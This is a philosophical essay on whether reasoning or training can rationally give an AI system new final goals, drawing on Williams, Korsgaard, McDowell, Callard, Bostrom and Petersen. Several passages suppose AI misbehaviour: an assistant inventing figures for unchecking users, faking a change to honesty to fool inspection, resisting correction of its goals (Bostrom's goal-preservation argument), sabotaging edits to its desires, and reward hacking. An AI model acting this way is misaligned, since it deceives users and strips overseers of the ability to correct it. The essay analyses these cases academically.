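This choice is ordinary means-end reasoning. The successor's final goal can be fully explained by beliefs and desires, but they are those of its predecessor, which never valued honesty for its own sake. If the assistant retrained itself instead of building a successor, the same system would reason its way to wanting a new final goal and then acquire it through a rewrite of its parameters. Only the decision, not the rewrite, would belong to the narrow T. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* also allows for this kind of case, since DEDRA may learn about the demon and form desires about his edits. The paper's author expects that she would by default try to sabotage him to protect what she already wants, though she might come to endorse him.

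When a system chooses its successor's goals on purpose, something close to Jebari and Lundborg's principle still holds, because each new goal serves an old one. But the principle doesn't cover goals that nobody chose. In the coding experiments by Wang and colleagues, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write insecure code, and training GPT-4o on that code made it broadly malicious. A model that wrote careless training examples without being asked to could change its successor in the same way, even if neither the model nor its developers wanted that result.

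## The claim that reasons must be reachable by deliberation

Training can give a system goals that it could not have reasoned its way to, but it may or may not be rational for the system to have those goals or act on them. The best-known argument for tying rationality to what an agent can reach by reasoning is about reasons for action. In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1979) argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motives she already has. He was opposing a view associated with Kant, who, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that knowing an action to be right is enough to give a person a reason to do it, whatever she wants. Williams called such reasons external and doubted that there are any.

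### Gin, petrol and family honour

Williams starts from a simple model on which an agent has a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of his desires. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and his belief explain his action, just as they would if the bottle had held gin. Yet it would be very odd to say that he had a reason to drink petrol. Williams concludes that the man only thinks he has a reason, although he acts rationally relative to his false belief. A desire gives no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong that the action would satisfy it.

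An agent can also have a reason without knowing it. Phan (2008), in *Are There Internal Reasons?*, adds to the example a bottle of real gin in the next room, which gives the man a reason to go there even though he doesn't know about it. Williams allows such cases but thinks the unknown fact must be fairly closely related to what the agent is doing. Otherwise we would say only that the agent would have a reason if he knew the fact.

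Williams calls everything that can move an agent to act the agent's "subjective motivational set". It contains desires, loyalties, projects, dispositions to value things and patterns of emotional reaction. None of these has to be selfish. In the wording he settled on in 2001, an agent has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads from the agent's motivational set to doing it.

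Williams uses Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave to show what this excludes. Owen's family tell him he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and deliberating from his own motives would never lead him to enlist. His family would not withdraw their claim if they learned this, so they must mean that he has an external reason. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero recalls a harsher example of Williams's, a husband who is nasty to his wife and has no motive that could lead him, through deliberation, to be nicer. On Williams's view, he has no reason to be nicer to her.

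Many people find that hard to accept. Williams answers that we can still criticize such a person in plenty of other ways. We can call him inconsiderate, cruel or selfish, or say that things would be a lot better if he changed. But if we insist that he is irrational when nothing he cares about gives him a reason to change, Williams says we are bluffing.

### What Williams counts as deliberation

The condition would be much stricter if deliberation meant only finding means to ends. Williams does not count discovering a means as practical reasoning in itself. He gives as a clear example of practical reasoning the conclusion that one has reason to do something because it would be the most convenient or pleasant way to get what one wants, which depends on one's other desires too. An agent can also work out an order that lets her satisfy several desires. When two desires conflict, she can consider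 which matters more to her, without assuming that both provide some common quantity. If she wants an entertaining evening, she can decide what would make it entertaining. She can also imagine in detail what a plan would involve, and as a result lose her desire for it or form a new one.

Williams therefore permits many more steps than the narrow T, under which the honest assistant could reach honesty only as a means. If the assistant could also work out what counts as completing a task, it might conclude that a report with an invented figure is not a completed report. It would then have a reason to admit the gap even to a user who never checks. Honesty would still not be a final goal, since it would depend on the assistant's wish to complete the task. Imagination may go further, because Williams says it can create new desires and does not say they must serve old ones.

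Bernard Williams declines to say exactly where deliberation stops, writing that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". He regards this vagueness as a merit because he thinks practical reasoning really is vague in this way. One consequence, Bagley argues in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, is that a person may be able to reach several different conclusions soundly by weighing the same considerations differently. There may then be no fact about what she would conclude, only about what she could. A goal might therefore be reachable for an agent who could have deliberated just as soundly and ended up without it.

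### The argument against external reasons

Williams never numbers the steps of his argument, but they are roughly these:

1. If something is a reason for a person to act, she could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain her action.
2. Only what motivates a person can explain what she intentionally does. An external reason would hold whatever her motives were, so it could not explain her action by itself. It could help to do so only if she came to believe that she had it.
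3. Someone who lacks the relevant motive and comes to believe this must gain a new motivation. If the reason is a real one, she gains the motivation because she comes to believe in the reason, and she comes to believe in it by considering the matter correctly.
4. To consider the matter correctly is to deliberate correctly. So anyone who says that she has an external reason implies that rational deliberation would move her to act, whatever motives she started with.
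5. Deliberation has to start from motives the agent already has. If she could deliberate her way from them to the new motivation, the reason would be internal after all. If she could not, she has nothing to deliberate from.
6. So claims that people have external reasons are false.

The third step excludes some ways of changing one's mind. Owen's family might give a speech so moving that he comes to want a military career and to believe he has reason to pursue one. This would not satisfy those who believe in external reasons, because they want Owen to have seen something true, and a moving speech can persuade people whether or not it is true.

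Williams also considers the reply that a rational person is disposed to do whatever she believes she has reason to do, so the belief can move her without any earlier motive. He thinks this only postpones the difficulty, because if her belief is that rational deliberation would move her, we still need to know how that could have been true before she believed it. His conclusion is more cautious than the sixth step. He finds it "very plausible" that all such claims are false, and later suggests that some are incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else.

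### Korsgaard's objection and Finlay's reading

The most influential objection is to the fifth step. In *Skepticism about practical reason*, Christine Korsgaard (1986) argues that doubts about whether pure practical reason can motivate anyone always presuppose doubts about whether it gives any guidance on what to do. Suppose reason alone required everyone to keep their promises. A rational person would then be able to act on this requirement just by being rational, and that ability would belong to her motivational set. A rule that reasons must be able to motivate rational people therefore excludes nothing until we know what reason requires.

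Williams largely accepted this. According to *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (Finlay 2009), Williams later wrote that he had no basic disagreement with Korsgaard on the point, and he described Kant as believing only in internal reasons. If every agent has a faculty of reason that would move her to be moral when she used it properly, moral reasons are internal for everyone. Williams doubted that we have such a faculty, but his condition does not settle whether we do. *Practical reason and the requirements of internalism* argues against Korsgaard that she can turn the requirement against Humeans only by first reading Kantian ideas of rationality into it. *Reason and Practical Regret* objects that, as she applies it, the requirement is trivial because it rules out no theory of practical reason.

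Finlay thinks nearly everyone has misread Williams. On the usual reading, a consideration is a reason for someone only if it can motivate him, and it can motivate him only if something in his motivational set makes this possible. This rules out external reasons by definition. But "can motivate" and "motivational set" each have two meanings, and Finlay finds a serious fault in each of the four combinations.

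| What "can motivate" means | If the set holds only desire-like states | If the set holds every disposition to be moved |
|---|---|---|
| Would motivate him if he were ideally rational | Assumes that reason only serves existing desires, which Korsgaard disputes | Is compatible with Kant, but assumes that becoming rational could not give him a new disposition |
| Would motivate him after sound deliberation | Assumes without argument that all motivation comes from earlier desires | Needs a first premise that already amounts to the conclusion |

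Finlay himself reads Williams as analysing what it means to call something a reason. On this reading, calling the gin in a glass a reason for a man to drink it means that the gin explains why he would be inclined to drink it if he deliberated soundly. An external reason would have to explain why he would act and yet be independent of everything in his psychology. He could have no evidence for such an explanation, because he can judge that something would move him only if he finds at least a disposition to be moved by it. The fact that he would be moved once convinced is not evidence either, because the same would be true of anything else he had talked himself into. Finlay compares this self-persuasion to Baron Munchausen lifting himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

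This reading avoids Korsgaard's objection because it needs no premise about where motivation ultimately comes from. It depends on the claim that a reason for action is a kind of explanation of why the agent would act, which Finlay regards as the argument's weakest point. He suggests that a reason may instead explain why an action would be good in some respect, and facts about what is good need not depend on what could motivate the agent.

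According to Brunero, few of the philosophers who claim to understand Williams's argument are convinced by it, and some have looked for better ones. Julia Markovits argues by analogy with reasons for belief. Apart from what experience supplies, she says, these depend only on what a person already believes and on the standards of good reasoning, so reasons for action should depend in the same way on what the person already desires. Brunero replies with the case of a careful doctor who has no way of knowing that a patient will react badly to a drug. We excuse her for failing to believe that it will harm him, so it is natural to say that she had no reason to believe it. But if she knows about the reaction and prescribes the drug anyway because she does not care, her indifference does not excuse her, so the analogy fails.

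### McDowell on upbringing and conversion

John McDowell objected to the fourth step, which equates considering a matter correctly with deliberating correctly. He pointed out in 1995 that people may come to see a matter correctly in other ways. He takes from Aristotle the idea that a good upbringing shapes a person's practical understanding, so that she recognises demands that existed whether or not she knew of them. For example, a child who grows up among considerate people learns to notice when someone has been left out of a game and to see this as a reason to invite them in. She need not have worked this out from anything she wanted before. An adult who never had such an upbringing might need something like a conversion. He could not have reached his new motives by deliberating from his old ones, but on McDowell's view he may still have come to see a reason he had all along.

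Finlay reports Williams's reply that a statement about a person's reasons should tell us something distinctive about him. If we say only what a virtuous person would do in his place, we are measuring him against an ideal. One might object that Williams also idealises people, since he corrects their false beliefs before deciding what they have reason to do. He answers that anyone who deliberates already has an interest in getting the facts and the reasoning right, but not everyone has an interest in being good. He conceded to McDowell, however, that he had been wrong to rely so much on the word "irrational". McDowell does not need to call the unconverted man irrational, because he can say instead that the man fails to see something.

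McDowell must then explain how to tell a conversion that lets someone see a reason he already had from one that merely changes him. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* suggests that the justification one can give for a conversion depends partly on its mechanism. But the mechanism cannot be the whole answer. If family honour did give Owen a reason to enlist, his family's speech might have made him see it; if it did not, the same speech made him believe something false. To know which had happened, we would need an independent way of finding out what reasons there are.

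### Lillehammer on sound deliberation

Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, argues that Williams has no good account of what makes a deliberative route sound. If the standard depends on what the agent wants, then someone who wanted to follow an inconsistent principle, such as maximising and minimising happiness at the same time, would be deliberating soundly when he tried to follow it. If the standard doesn't depend on what anyone wants, Lillehammer argues, then everyone has reason to deliberate in some ways rather than others, regardless of their desires. Since deliberating is something people do, these would be external reasons for action, which Williams denies that anyone has.

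He also describes a man too insensitive to imagine how his actions affect other people. If the man could imagine this, he would want to behave differently, but he could gain that ability only through something like therapy. As he is, no sound deliberation available to him would lead him to that desire. A defender of internal reasons can appeal to what the man would want for himself if his imagination worked properly. Lillehammer thinks this again brings in standards that don't come from the man's desires.

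The charge of self-defeat seems too strong. The rules of arithmetic determine whether a sum is correct even for someone who has no reason to do it. In the same way, there could be a standard for sound deliberation even if some people have no reason to deliberate, and Williams needs only the standard. Lillehammer considers a related defence, that the norms governing belief could supply the standard, and replies that an agent may have no reason to observe those norms. That may be true, but a deliberative route could be sound even if nobody has a reason to take it. His complaint that nobody has said exactly which routes are sound is stronger. He adds that his argument does not show that there are external reasons, since showing this would require the same missing account.

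### Having a reason and having a goal

None of these works discusses trained AI systems, so we can only infer what they imply about installed goals. Williams's condition is about reasons for action, and a person can have a goal without having any reason to pursue it. The man with the petrol has the goal of drinking what is in the bottle but no reason to drink it. Conversely, someone who wants to cure her headache may have a reason to take the tablets in her bag, but no goal of taking them because she has forgotten about them.

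After training, the honest assistant's utility function u′ values honesty for its own sake, so its motivational set includes a desire for honesty as well as a desire to complete tasks. It can easily get from that desire to admitting a gap in a report by deliberation, even when it is certain that nobody will check. So Williams gives us no ground for denying that the assistant has a reason to be honest from the moment training ends. His condition concerns whether an agent can deliberate from its current desires to an action, and places no requirement on how the agent came to have those desires. It therefore doesn't support the historical claim that a goal is rational only if the agent acquired it by permitted steps.

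Two passages in *Internal and external reasons* point the same way. Williams says that if Owen came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, he would then have an internal reason, even if the belief came from a moving speech. This example is less clear than it looks, because if Owen's new motive depends on thinking that he has a reason regardless of what he wants, then by Williams's own account it depends on a false belief. At the end of the paper, Williams asks whether it is irrational to be moved by a sense of fairness, and answers that it is not, in any sense in which the question makes sense.

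An installed goal can still fail to provide a reason if it depends on a false belief. Suppose training leaves an assistant wanting to flatter its users only because it falsely believes that people learn more when they are flattered. Like the man's desire to drink from the bottle, this desire gives it no reason to act. The same would be true if the assistant had reasoned its way to flattery from that belief. A final goal that rests on no belief cannot be corrected this way, whether the goal is good or bad. If training on insecure code gave a model a real desire to harm people, the model would have an internal reason to harm them, just as the nasty husband has none to be kind. Williams could still call such a model cruel, and other people could have excellent reasons to stop it.

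The condition does have consequences for a system that lacks a goal. Before training, the assistant has no internal reason to be honest with a user who never checks, provided that a report with an invented figure still counts as complete. It also has no internal reason to adopt honesty as a final goal, unless adopting it would serve something else the assistant wants. Adopting a goal is an action, so the assistant could have an internal reason to do it if, as in the successor example, users gave more work to systems that valued honesty for its own sake. Without a connection of this kind, developers cannot say that the assistant is overlooking a reason it already has. They would have to give it a new motive. But if the assistant had the kind of practical reason that Korsgaard defends, and this by itself required honesty, the assistant would have an internal reason to be honest whatever else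 it wanted.

### Whether training is like an upbringing

McDowell's argument seems to support a more ambitious claim, that developers can regard training as a respectable source of goals. A child who learns to be considerate does not infer her new concern from her old desires, and we do not usually think less of the concern for that reason. It would be inconsistent to reject an AI system's concern for honesty merely because the system did not reason its way to it. Lillehammer's example of an insensitive man strengthens the comparison, because it shows that an agent may be unable to reason well about certain things until it has changed in a way that its own reasoning could not have brought about.

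That defends training against one objection, but it does not show that the goals training produces are good. On McDowell's view, a conversion is valuable because the person comes to see reasons that really exist. The same algorithm can train a system to give honest answers or to write insecure code. Whether the system has learned to see something or has merely changed depends on whether what it now cares about is worth caring about, and we cannot learn that from the training process. The same is true of upbringing. The Wingraves would no doubt have said that a boy who longed to be a soldier had been well brought up.

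The comparison also has weaknesses. A child usually has affections and dislikes that her parents can appeal to. She wants her friends to like her and can imagine being left out herself, so she may learn some things by the sort of deliberation that Williams allows. A neural network at the start of pre-training has random parameters and, as far as anyone knows, no motives to appeal to. By the time developers train it to be an assistant, it can represent many points of view but may have no settled one of its own. Parents can also explain their corrections, and a child can ask why and sometimes show that her parents are wrong. A reward changes the model's parameters whether or not the model has any view about it. Developers could narrow this gap by training a model on explanations of its goals and giving it chances to object, but they would still have to find out whether its objections affected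 what it became.

The result McDowell has in mind is a person who can recognise what matters in situations new to her. To tell whether training had produced something like this rather than just a habit of admitting gaps, researchers would have to test the system in unfamiliar cases, such as when a true statement was likely to mislead.

Williams explains why we bring people up as we do without relying on McDowell's idea that they come to see reasons that were there all along. He thinks that, insofar as the question makes sense, it is rational for a society to bring people up to be moved by fairness. He says we have reason to encourage such motives in others, for instance because we have them ourselves. If we extend this to AI, what developers and users care about can give developers good reasons to train a system to be honest, even if the system had no reason to become honest beforehand.

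## The claim that reasoning can lead to new final goals

Bernard Williams allowed that deliberation could give a person new desires but did not say exactly how. Other philosophers have described specific ways reasoning might lead someone to a new final goal, one she pursues for its own sake. Most of them expand T, the set of permitted steps, beyond updating beliefs and choosing means. Writers on AI have asked whether a machine could change its final goals in similar ways, and whether it would have any reason to.

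### The goal of having goals

In *Choosing Ends*, David Schmidtz (2008) argues that ordinary means-end reasoning is enough to lead someone to new final goals. His example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do with her life but knows she wants to do something. She concludes that becoming a surgeon would give her the career she is looking for, so she goes to medical school, and in time she pursues surgery for its own sake. Her teenage goal was to acquire other goals. Schmidtz calls such goals "maieutic", after the Greek word for midwifery.

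Schmidtz argues that surgery can be a final goal for Kate even though she chose it as a means to having a career, because her reasons for choosing a goal can differ from her later reasons for pursuing it. For example, he may have cultivated a love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but he could still want to write after he retires. If Kate had become a surgeon only for prestige, she would lose her reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. But she achieves the goal of settling on a career by choosing surgery. After that, she no longer has that goal, though she still has the goal of being a surgeon.

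Schmidtz also tries to explain why anyone would want new goals. Having something to live for strengthens a person's will to survive, and survival then becomes a means to the things she lives for. He compares the original desire to survive to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, rather than to a foundation. A desire for happiness or a dislike of boredom could also lead someone to seek new goals. But he accepts that the process must start from some desire.

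Means-end reasoning explains Kate's decision to go to medical school, but it does not by itself explain how surgery came to matter to her. Schmidtz says that people often grow into their commitments through habit, which is not a form of inference. The narrow T therefore includes her decision as a permitted step but excludes the process of growing into a commitment to surgery.

We could add a step to T to cover the growth. In this step, which we can call chosen acquisition, an agent decides by permitted steps to acquire a goal, and the process it has chosen then gives it that goal. If T includes chosen acquisition, Kate's love of surgery is reachable, but so is the love of surgery that someone gets from a pill she has sensibly decided to take. Schmidtz's claim allows for this, because he argues only that final ends can be rational as choices and leaves open whether anything can be said about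 the rationality of the ends themselves.

### Making a vague goal specific

Some goals are too vague to act on. Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, imagines a politician who wants Paris to have a transport system that takes people from any point to any other without a transfer. The politician has to make the idea more concrete before engineers can work on it. David Wiggins (1975) and Henry Richardson (1994) argued that working out what an end consists of is a way of reasoning about ends.

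Richardson asked whether such reasoning needs an "umpire", some highest goal that settles every conflict. The alternative is to look for the version of a vague end that best fits the agent's other ends and beliefs, any of which may also need revising. In *Machines learning values*, Steve Petersen (2020) compares this search for coherence to planning the tables at a wedding. The planner scores each pair of guests for how well they get on, then looks for the arrangement with the highest total, without fixing any guest's seat in advance.

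This may not produce a new final goal. Schmidtz points out that someone can decide to run two miles as her way of getting exercise without deliberating about whether to exercise. Her goal of running still depends on her wish for exercise.

Petersen discusses a harder case, Dickens's Scrooge, who starts out hoarding wealth and ends up spreading good cheer. We can say that Scrooge gained a new final goal, or that he always wanted to be happy and found out what would make him so. Petersen accepts either as learning a final value, but the difference matters for reachability. If Scrooge is generous only because he believes that happiness consists in generosity, he would stop if he became convinced that he was wrong. If generosity has become a final goal, he might carry on even if it made him somewhat less happy, but then he has done more than make a vague goal specific.

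### Making a set of desires coherent

Michael Smith, who gave the account of how beliefs and desires respond differently to perception, thought reasoning could create new final goals. In a 1995 passage that Callard quotes, he wrote that "systematic reasoning creates new underived desires and destroys old." In his view, the new desires seem better to the person who has them because their whole set of desires is now more rational, just as a revised set of beliefs about value seems better than the old one.

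Suppose a man wants to look after his sick sister, visit a lonely neighbour and protect a colleague from a bully. He notices that a general desire to relieve suffering would make sense of all three desires, much as a theory makes sense of separate observations, and he comes to have that desire. This desire is neither a means to helping his sister nor a more specific version of wanting to help her. It can also lead him to help a stranger, who wasn't the concern of any of his original desires. If T contains this step, an agent can reach a new final goal.

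Callard objects that judging that one ought to value something is different from valuing it. A feminist might conclude from her other values that she ought to care about some form of political activism, and still feel indifferent to it. A defender of Smith can reply that she is being irrational, since a fully rational person's desires would follow their judgement. But this reply assumes that reason can take someone from beliefs about value to desires, which Humeans reject.

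Coherence also doesn't determine which desires to change. The man in the example could make his desires coherent by ceasing to care about his neighbour. To explain why he should extend his concern instead, we have to say more about what makes one coherent set of desires better than another.

### Callard's dilemma about self-creation

Callard thinks all such accounts face a dilemma, which she adapts from Galen Strawson's argument against moral responsibility. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, the person has only worked out what they were already committed to. If it does not follow, the person has changed, but the change seems to be an accident or somebody else's doing.

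She tests this on a person who values one thing, E, and discovers that another, M, is a means to it. Valuing M as a means gives the person no new end. If the person used to hate M, overcoming that hatred looks like a real change, but we need to know why they didn't give up E instead. If they cared more about E, or had other values that favoured it, they were again working out the consequences of what they already valued. If nothing favoured E, they adopted M on a whim.

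If the person acquired the relevant values earlier, we must still explain how she did so. Callard considers Sartre's young man, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the resistance. If he already cared deeply about both, his choice develops a value he already had, and we still haven't explained where that value came from.

The dilemma is about whether people can create their own values, which is not quite the same as whether they can acquire values rationally. Even if Kate has no decisive reason to prefer surgery to some other career, Schmidtz says she can rationally pick one and pursue it, just as someone can rationally buy one of several equally suitable cars rather than go without. Reasoning then explains why she adopted a career, but not why she chose surgery in particular. The second half of the dilemma is a stronger objection to the claim that she created her love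 of surgery than to the claim that she is rational to pursue surgery.

Callard answers by first separating two requirements. Continuity requires that the standards for one self depend in some way on the other's. Novelty requires that the later self have a value that does not depend on the earlier self's values. These conflict only if the earlier self has to set the standards for the later one, and Callard argues that the later self can set the standards for the earlier one instead.

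Callard's main example is someone learning to appreciate classical music. The student has an inkling that the music is valuable and senses that she is missing something, so she measures her efforts against the music lover she hopes to become. She may pinch herself to stay awake during a symphony, which a music lover would not need to do. Pinching herself makes sense as a response to music only as a step toward listening without it. Callard calls this process aspiration. Unlike the person who undergoes McDowell's conversion, the aspirant works at the change herself.

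The student's present desires and ideas cause her to go to concerts, and her later appreciation of music makes clear why going was a good idea. Callard is therefore not claiming that the future causes the past. The role of this later appreciation also distinguishes aspiration from specification. Someone planning an entertaining evening knows why she is finishing her work in the afternoon, even if she hasn't decided what to do later, whereas an aspirant cannot yet fully say what her efforts are for.

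### Whether aspiration is a special kind of reasoning

Paul Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, agrees that people work to acquire new values but doubts that this is philosophically puzzling. Callard argues that aspirants act on a special kind of reason, which she calls proleptic. A proleptic reason has one side that appeals to the person as she is and another that reflects the person she is trying to be. Katsafanas responds with his own experience of running. He once hated it but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. As he kept running, it got easier, and he began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as his control over his fatigue. Eventually he loved running itself. He had enough ordinary reasons to run at each stage, although the reasons changed.

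He adds that few people fully understand their goals. A man arguing with a friend about who is at fault may not see the old resentments that motivate him, yet he is acting intentionally. The music student can say that people she respects value music and that she wants to find out why.

Katsafanas objects to proleptic reasons rather than to the dilemma itself, but his example suggests a less dramatic way to resolve the dilemma. He went running because of desires he already had, and running changed what he enjoyed. He did not infer his love of running from a wish for fresh air. If that love is reachable, it is reachable through chosen acquisition, since he deliberately tried to make himself enjoy running.

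Ben Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, argues that Callard says aspirants partly grasp a value but then treats them as if they did not grasp it at all. Callard writes, for instance, that their ignorance runs "all the way down". Wolfson thinks her examples are puzzling only because she leaves out the interest or pleasure that gets people started. Someone can want to try liver and onions without knowing what they will be like, and explaining this does not require a new theory of rationality.

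Wolfson also defends Williams's view of reasons against Callard. Callard describes two women, Sue and Anne, who enjoy music equally. Sue is content with how much she likes it, while Anne aspires to like it more. Callard says that only Anne has a reason to take a music class. She argues that Williams cannot explain this, because no deliberation could take Anne from her present motives to appreciating the full value of music. Wolfson replies that Anne, unlike Sue, is dissatisfied, and that dissatisfaction is a motive like any other, so Anne can deliberate from it to taking the class.

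Wolfson's reply explains how Anne begins. It doesn't need to show that she could have deduced the value of music from her dissatisfaction, because she can find out more as she goes. If he is right, aspiration combines familiar motives with a process that changes them. If Callard is right, the aspirant is also held to a standard that she cannot yet state. Either way, she must begin with some hint of the value. Her later self's approval of the change can't be enough, since someone hypnotized into loving music would approve too.

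### Whether a machine would keep its final goals

Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that artificial agents will tend to resist changes to their final goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent anyone, including itself, from altering them. The argument does not apply to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will change whenever it learns something relevant.

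Other considerations can outweigh this reason, and Bostrom lists four:

- **Social signalling.** An agent may miss out on deals if others do not trust it to keep its word. It might therefore adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so.
- **Other agents' preferences.** Others may care what goals the agent has, which can give it a reason to satisfy or frustrate them by changing.
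- **Preferences about its own goals.** It may have a final goal of being an agent that is motivated by, say, compassion.
- **Storage costs.** If part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision, the agent may delete it.

Bostrom notes that people sometimes change their final goals willingly. Someone may decide to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake only later. This resembles Kate's choice of surgery, and Bostrom likewise suggests that an existing value may explain the decision, such as wanting to become someone who cares about another person in this way.

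Wolfhart Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) argues against what he calls the finality argument, which he attributes to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. According to this argument, a rational agent judges every action by its current final goal, and changing that goal would make achieving it less likely, so the agent will never change it. Bostrom's 2012 conclusion was weaker because it allowed four exceptions. Totschnig's main objection, which applies to both versions, is that what an agent ultimately wants is not independent of what it believes about the world.

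His first argument is about what a goal means. A machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible must eventually decide whether an object shaped like a paper clip still counts as one when there is no paper left and nobody to use it. More precise wording would not solve this, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Anyone whose instructions mentioned phlogiston, a substance chemists once wrongly thought burning things released, would now have to decide what to do about it. As the machine learns more, it may therefore pursue something quite different under the same description.

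Reinterpretation is a good objection to the idea that a goal stays fixed as long as its wording does. Bostrom's argument explains why an agent would not choose to change its goal, but a machine that reinterprets its goal may think it is finally understanding that goal correctly. This resembles specification, since each new interpretation is an interpretation of the goal the machine had before.

Totschnig also argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand that goals need justification and have force only if they serve some value, and that it would reject a goal that served none. Totschnig calls this argument incontrovertible, but a machine could understand that people evaluate goals in this way and have no tendency to do so itself. To abandon a goal because it believes the goal is unjustified, the machine needs something like the step from beliefs about value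 to desires, so a Humean will say that Totschnig has assumed what he needed to prove.

He concludes that we need not fear a machine that turns everything into paper clips, but also that we cannot hope to build one that stays under our control. The first conclusion would offer little comfort even if the argument worked, because a machine that gave up paper clips might adopt a goal that is just as harmful.

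### Blending one value from many

Petersen considers the related question of whether a machine could learn a final goal. To learn, a system needs some measure of how far it is from where it should be. If it adjusts a goal to do better on that measure, doing well on the measure seems to be its real final goal. For example, the board-game program AlphaZero learns to value its queen more than its knights, but will sacrifice the queen whenever doing so wins the game.

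Petersen explains a partial solution to the problem that Bostrom had suggested. Suppose an AI's final goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. It might be 3% confident that one utility function matches the description and 17% confident in another, and act on an average of all the candidates weighted by its confidence in each. As it gathers evidence, its beliefs about which values the envelope describes could change, and its behaviour could change a great deal as a result, but its final goal would stay the same.

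Petersen proposes giving a system many simple final values and letting it blend them into a complex one by looking for coherence. He calls such an agent "miktotelic", from the Greek for a blended goal. He thinks people are a bit like this. We find food, sex and caring for children rewarding, and together these point towards something like happiness, though none of them is happiness by itself.

A mixture of rewards may also determine more precisely what a system wants. A machine rewarded only for seeing piles of paper clips can get its reward by taping a photograph of one to its camera. If it is also rewarded for feeling wire pass through its intake and hearing clips land on the pile, making paper clips becomes a more natural way to get all its rewards at once.

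The difficulty is deciding how much each simple value should count. Petersen illustrates this with a choice faced by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to decide between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. In Petersen's invented scores, Harvard gets 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, while Columbia gets 5, 6 and 9. Harvard wins by 67 to 61 if the three values are weighted 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 if they are weighted 3, 3 and 4.

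Petersen argues that some weights must be better than others, because we worry about getting such decisions right. He infers that the weights should serve a further, vaguer value, such as happiness, but this raises Callard's dilemma again. If Raiffa already had that value, he was finding out what it required, and if he did not, it is hard to see what would make one set of weights correct. Petersen suggests that coherence might be the true final goal of an agent like this, and that the agent could not learn it. He also warns that a system able to adjust its own goals may choose ones that are easy to satisfy, like someone who decides that the grapes she can't reach are probably sour.

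### Which routes lead to honesty

The honest assistant began with the utility function u, which assigns value only to completed tasks. Some of these mechanisms could give it honesty as a final goal, but nearly all of them require it to want something besides completed tasks.

| Mechanism | What the assistant would need besides u | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| A goal of having goals | A desire for something more to care about, and a way of growing into what it chooses | Honesty as a final goal, though many other goals would serve equally well |
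| Specification or reinterpretation | A belief that a report with an invented figure is not complete | Honesty as part of completing a task, not as a final goal |
| Coherence | Several desires that honesty would unify, such as quoting sources accurately and not misleading this user | Honesty as a final goal, if judging that it should value honesty can make it do so |
| Aspiration | An inkling that honesty is worth caring about, and a wish to appreciate it more | Honesty as a final goal, after practice |
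| Rejecting unjustified goals | A belief that honesty is justified, and a tendency to want what it believes is justified | Honesty as a final goal |
| Signalling or others' preferences | Users who give more work to assistants that value honesty, and the ability to change its own utility function | Honesty as a final goal |
| Preferences about its own goals | A final goal of being an agent that values honesty | Honesty as a final goal |
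| Storage costs | Nothing would help, since valuing honesty makes its utility function longer | No new goal |
| Blending | Several simple values related to honesty | A complex final goal that includes honesty, if the weights are right |

Only signalling can start from nothing more than the desire to complete tasks. With users who never check its figures, the assistant completes 80% of its tasks if it is honest and 90% if it bluffs. Becoming honest lets it complete more tasks if users give an honest assistant over 12.5% more work (0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125). As in the successor example, only the decision belongs to the narrow T, so the new goal is reachable only if T also includes chosen acquisition.

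This works only if users can tell whether the assistant has really changed. Suppose they give ten tasks to an assistant that passes their inspection. An honest one completes eight on average, but one that fooled them and kept bluffing would complete nine. An assistant with u would therefore prefer to fake the change if it could. Once it really has u′, it values honesty for its own sake, so by Bostrom's argument it has a reason to resist any change back to u, even if users stop rewarding honesty.

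### Goals with no link to anything the agent values

Suppose training left the assistant with a final desire for its replies to contain a prime number of words. No user cares about this, and it does not help to complete tasks or clarify what completing one involves. It does not unify any of the assistant's other desires, and the assistant had no earlier inkling that a prime word count was worth pursuing. None of these mechanisms could have led it to this goal.

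We can't tell that a goal is unreachable just from how odd it is. An assistant might have come to care about prime numbers merely because it wanted something new to care about, or because an eccentric user offered it more work for doing so. These links would be weak, but each would connect the new goal to something the assistant already wanted.

Training can instil a goal that has no link to the system's existing beliefs and desires. For example, it could favour replies with a prime number of words, regardless of what the assistant valued before. And a network at the start of pre-training presumably has no beliefs or desires that could serve as Schmidtz's launching pad, be made more coherent as Smith describes, or provide Callard's inkling of a new value.

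## The claim that final goals need no rational origin

The assistant could not have reasoned its way to its desire for prime word counts. On David Hume's view, this is no objection to the desire, because nobody reaches final goals by reasoning and reason has no standard for judging them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he proposed for artificial agents, is related but more limited. It is about which final goals an intelligent agent could have, not whether those goals are rational.

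### Hume on ends

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will* (1739), gives reason two tasks: working out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discovering causes and effects. Neither will move a person who doesn't already care about the result. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to pay what he owes. He learns from the total how much to hand over, but his desire to pay didn't come from the arithmetic.

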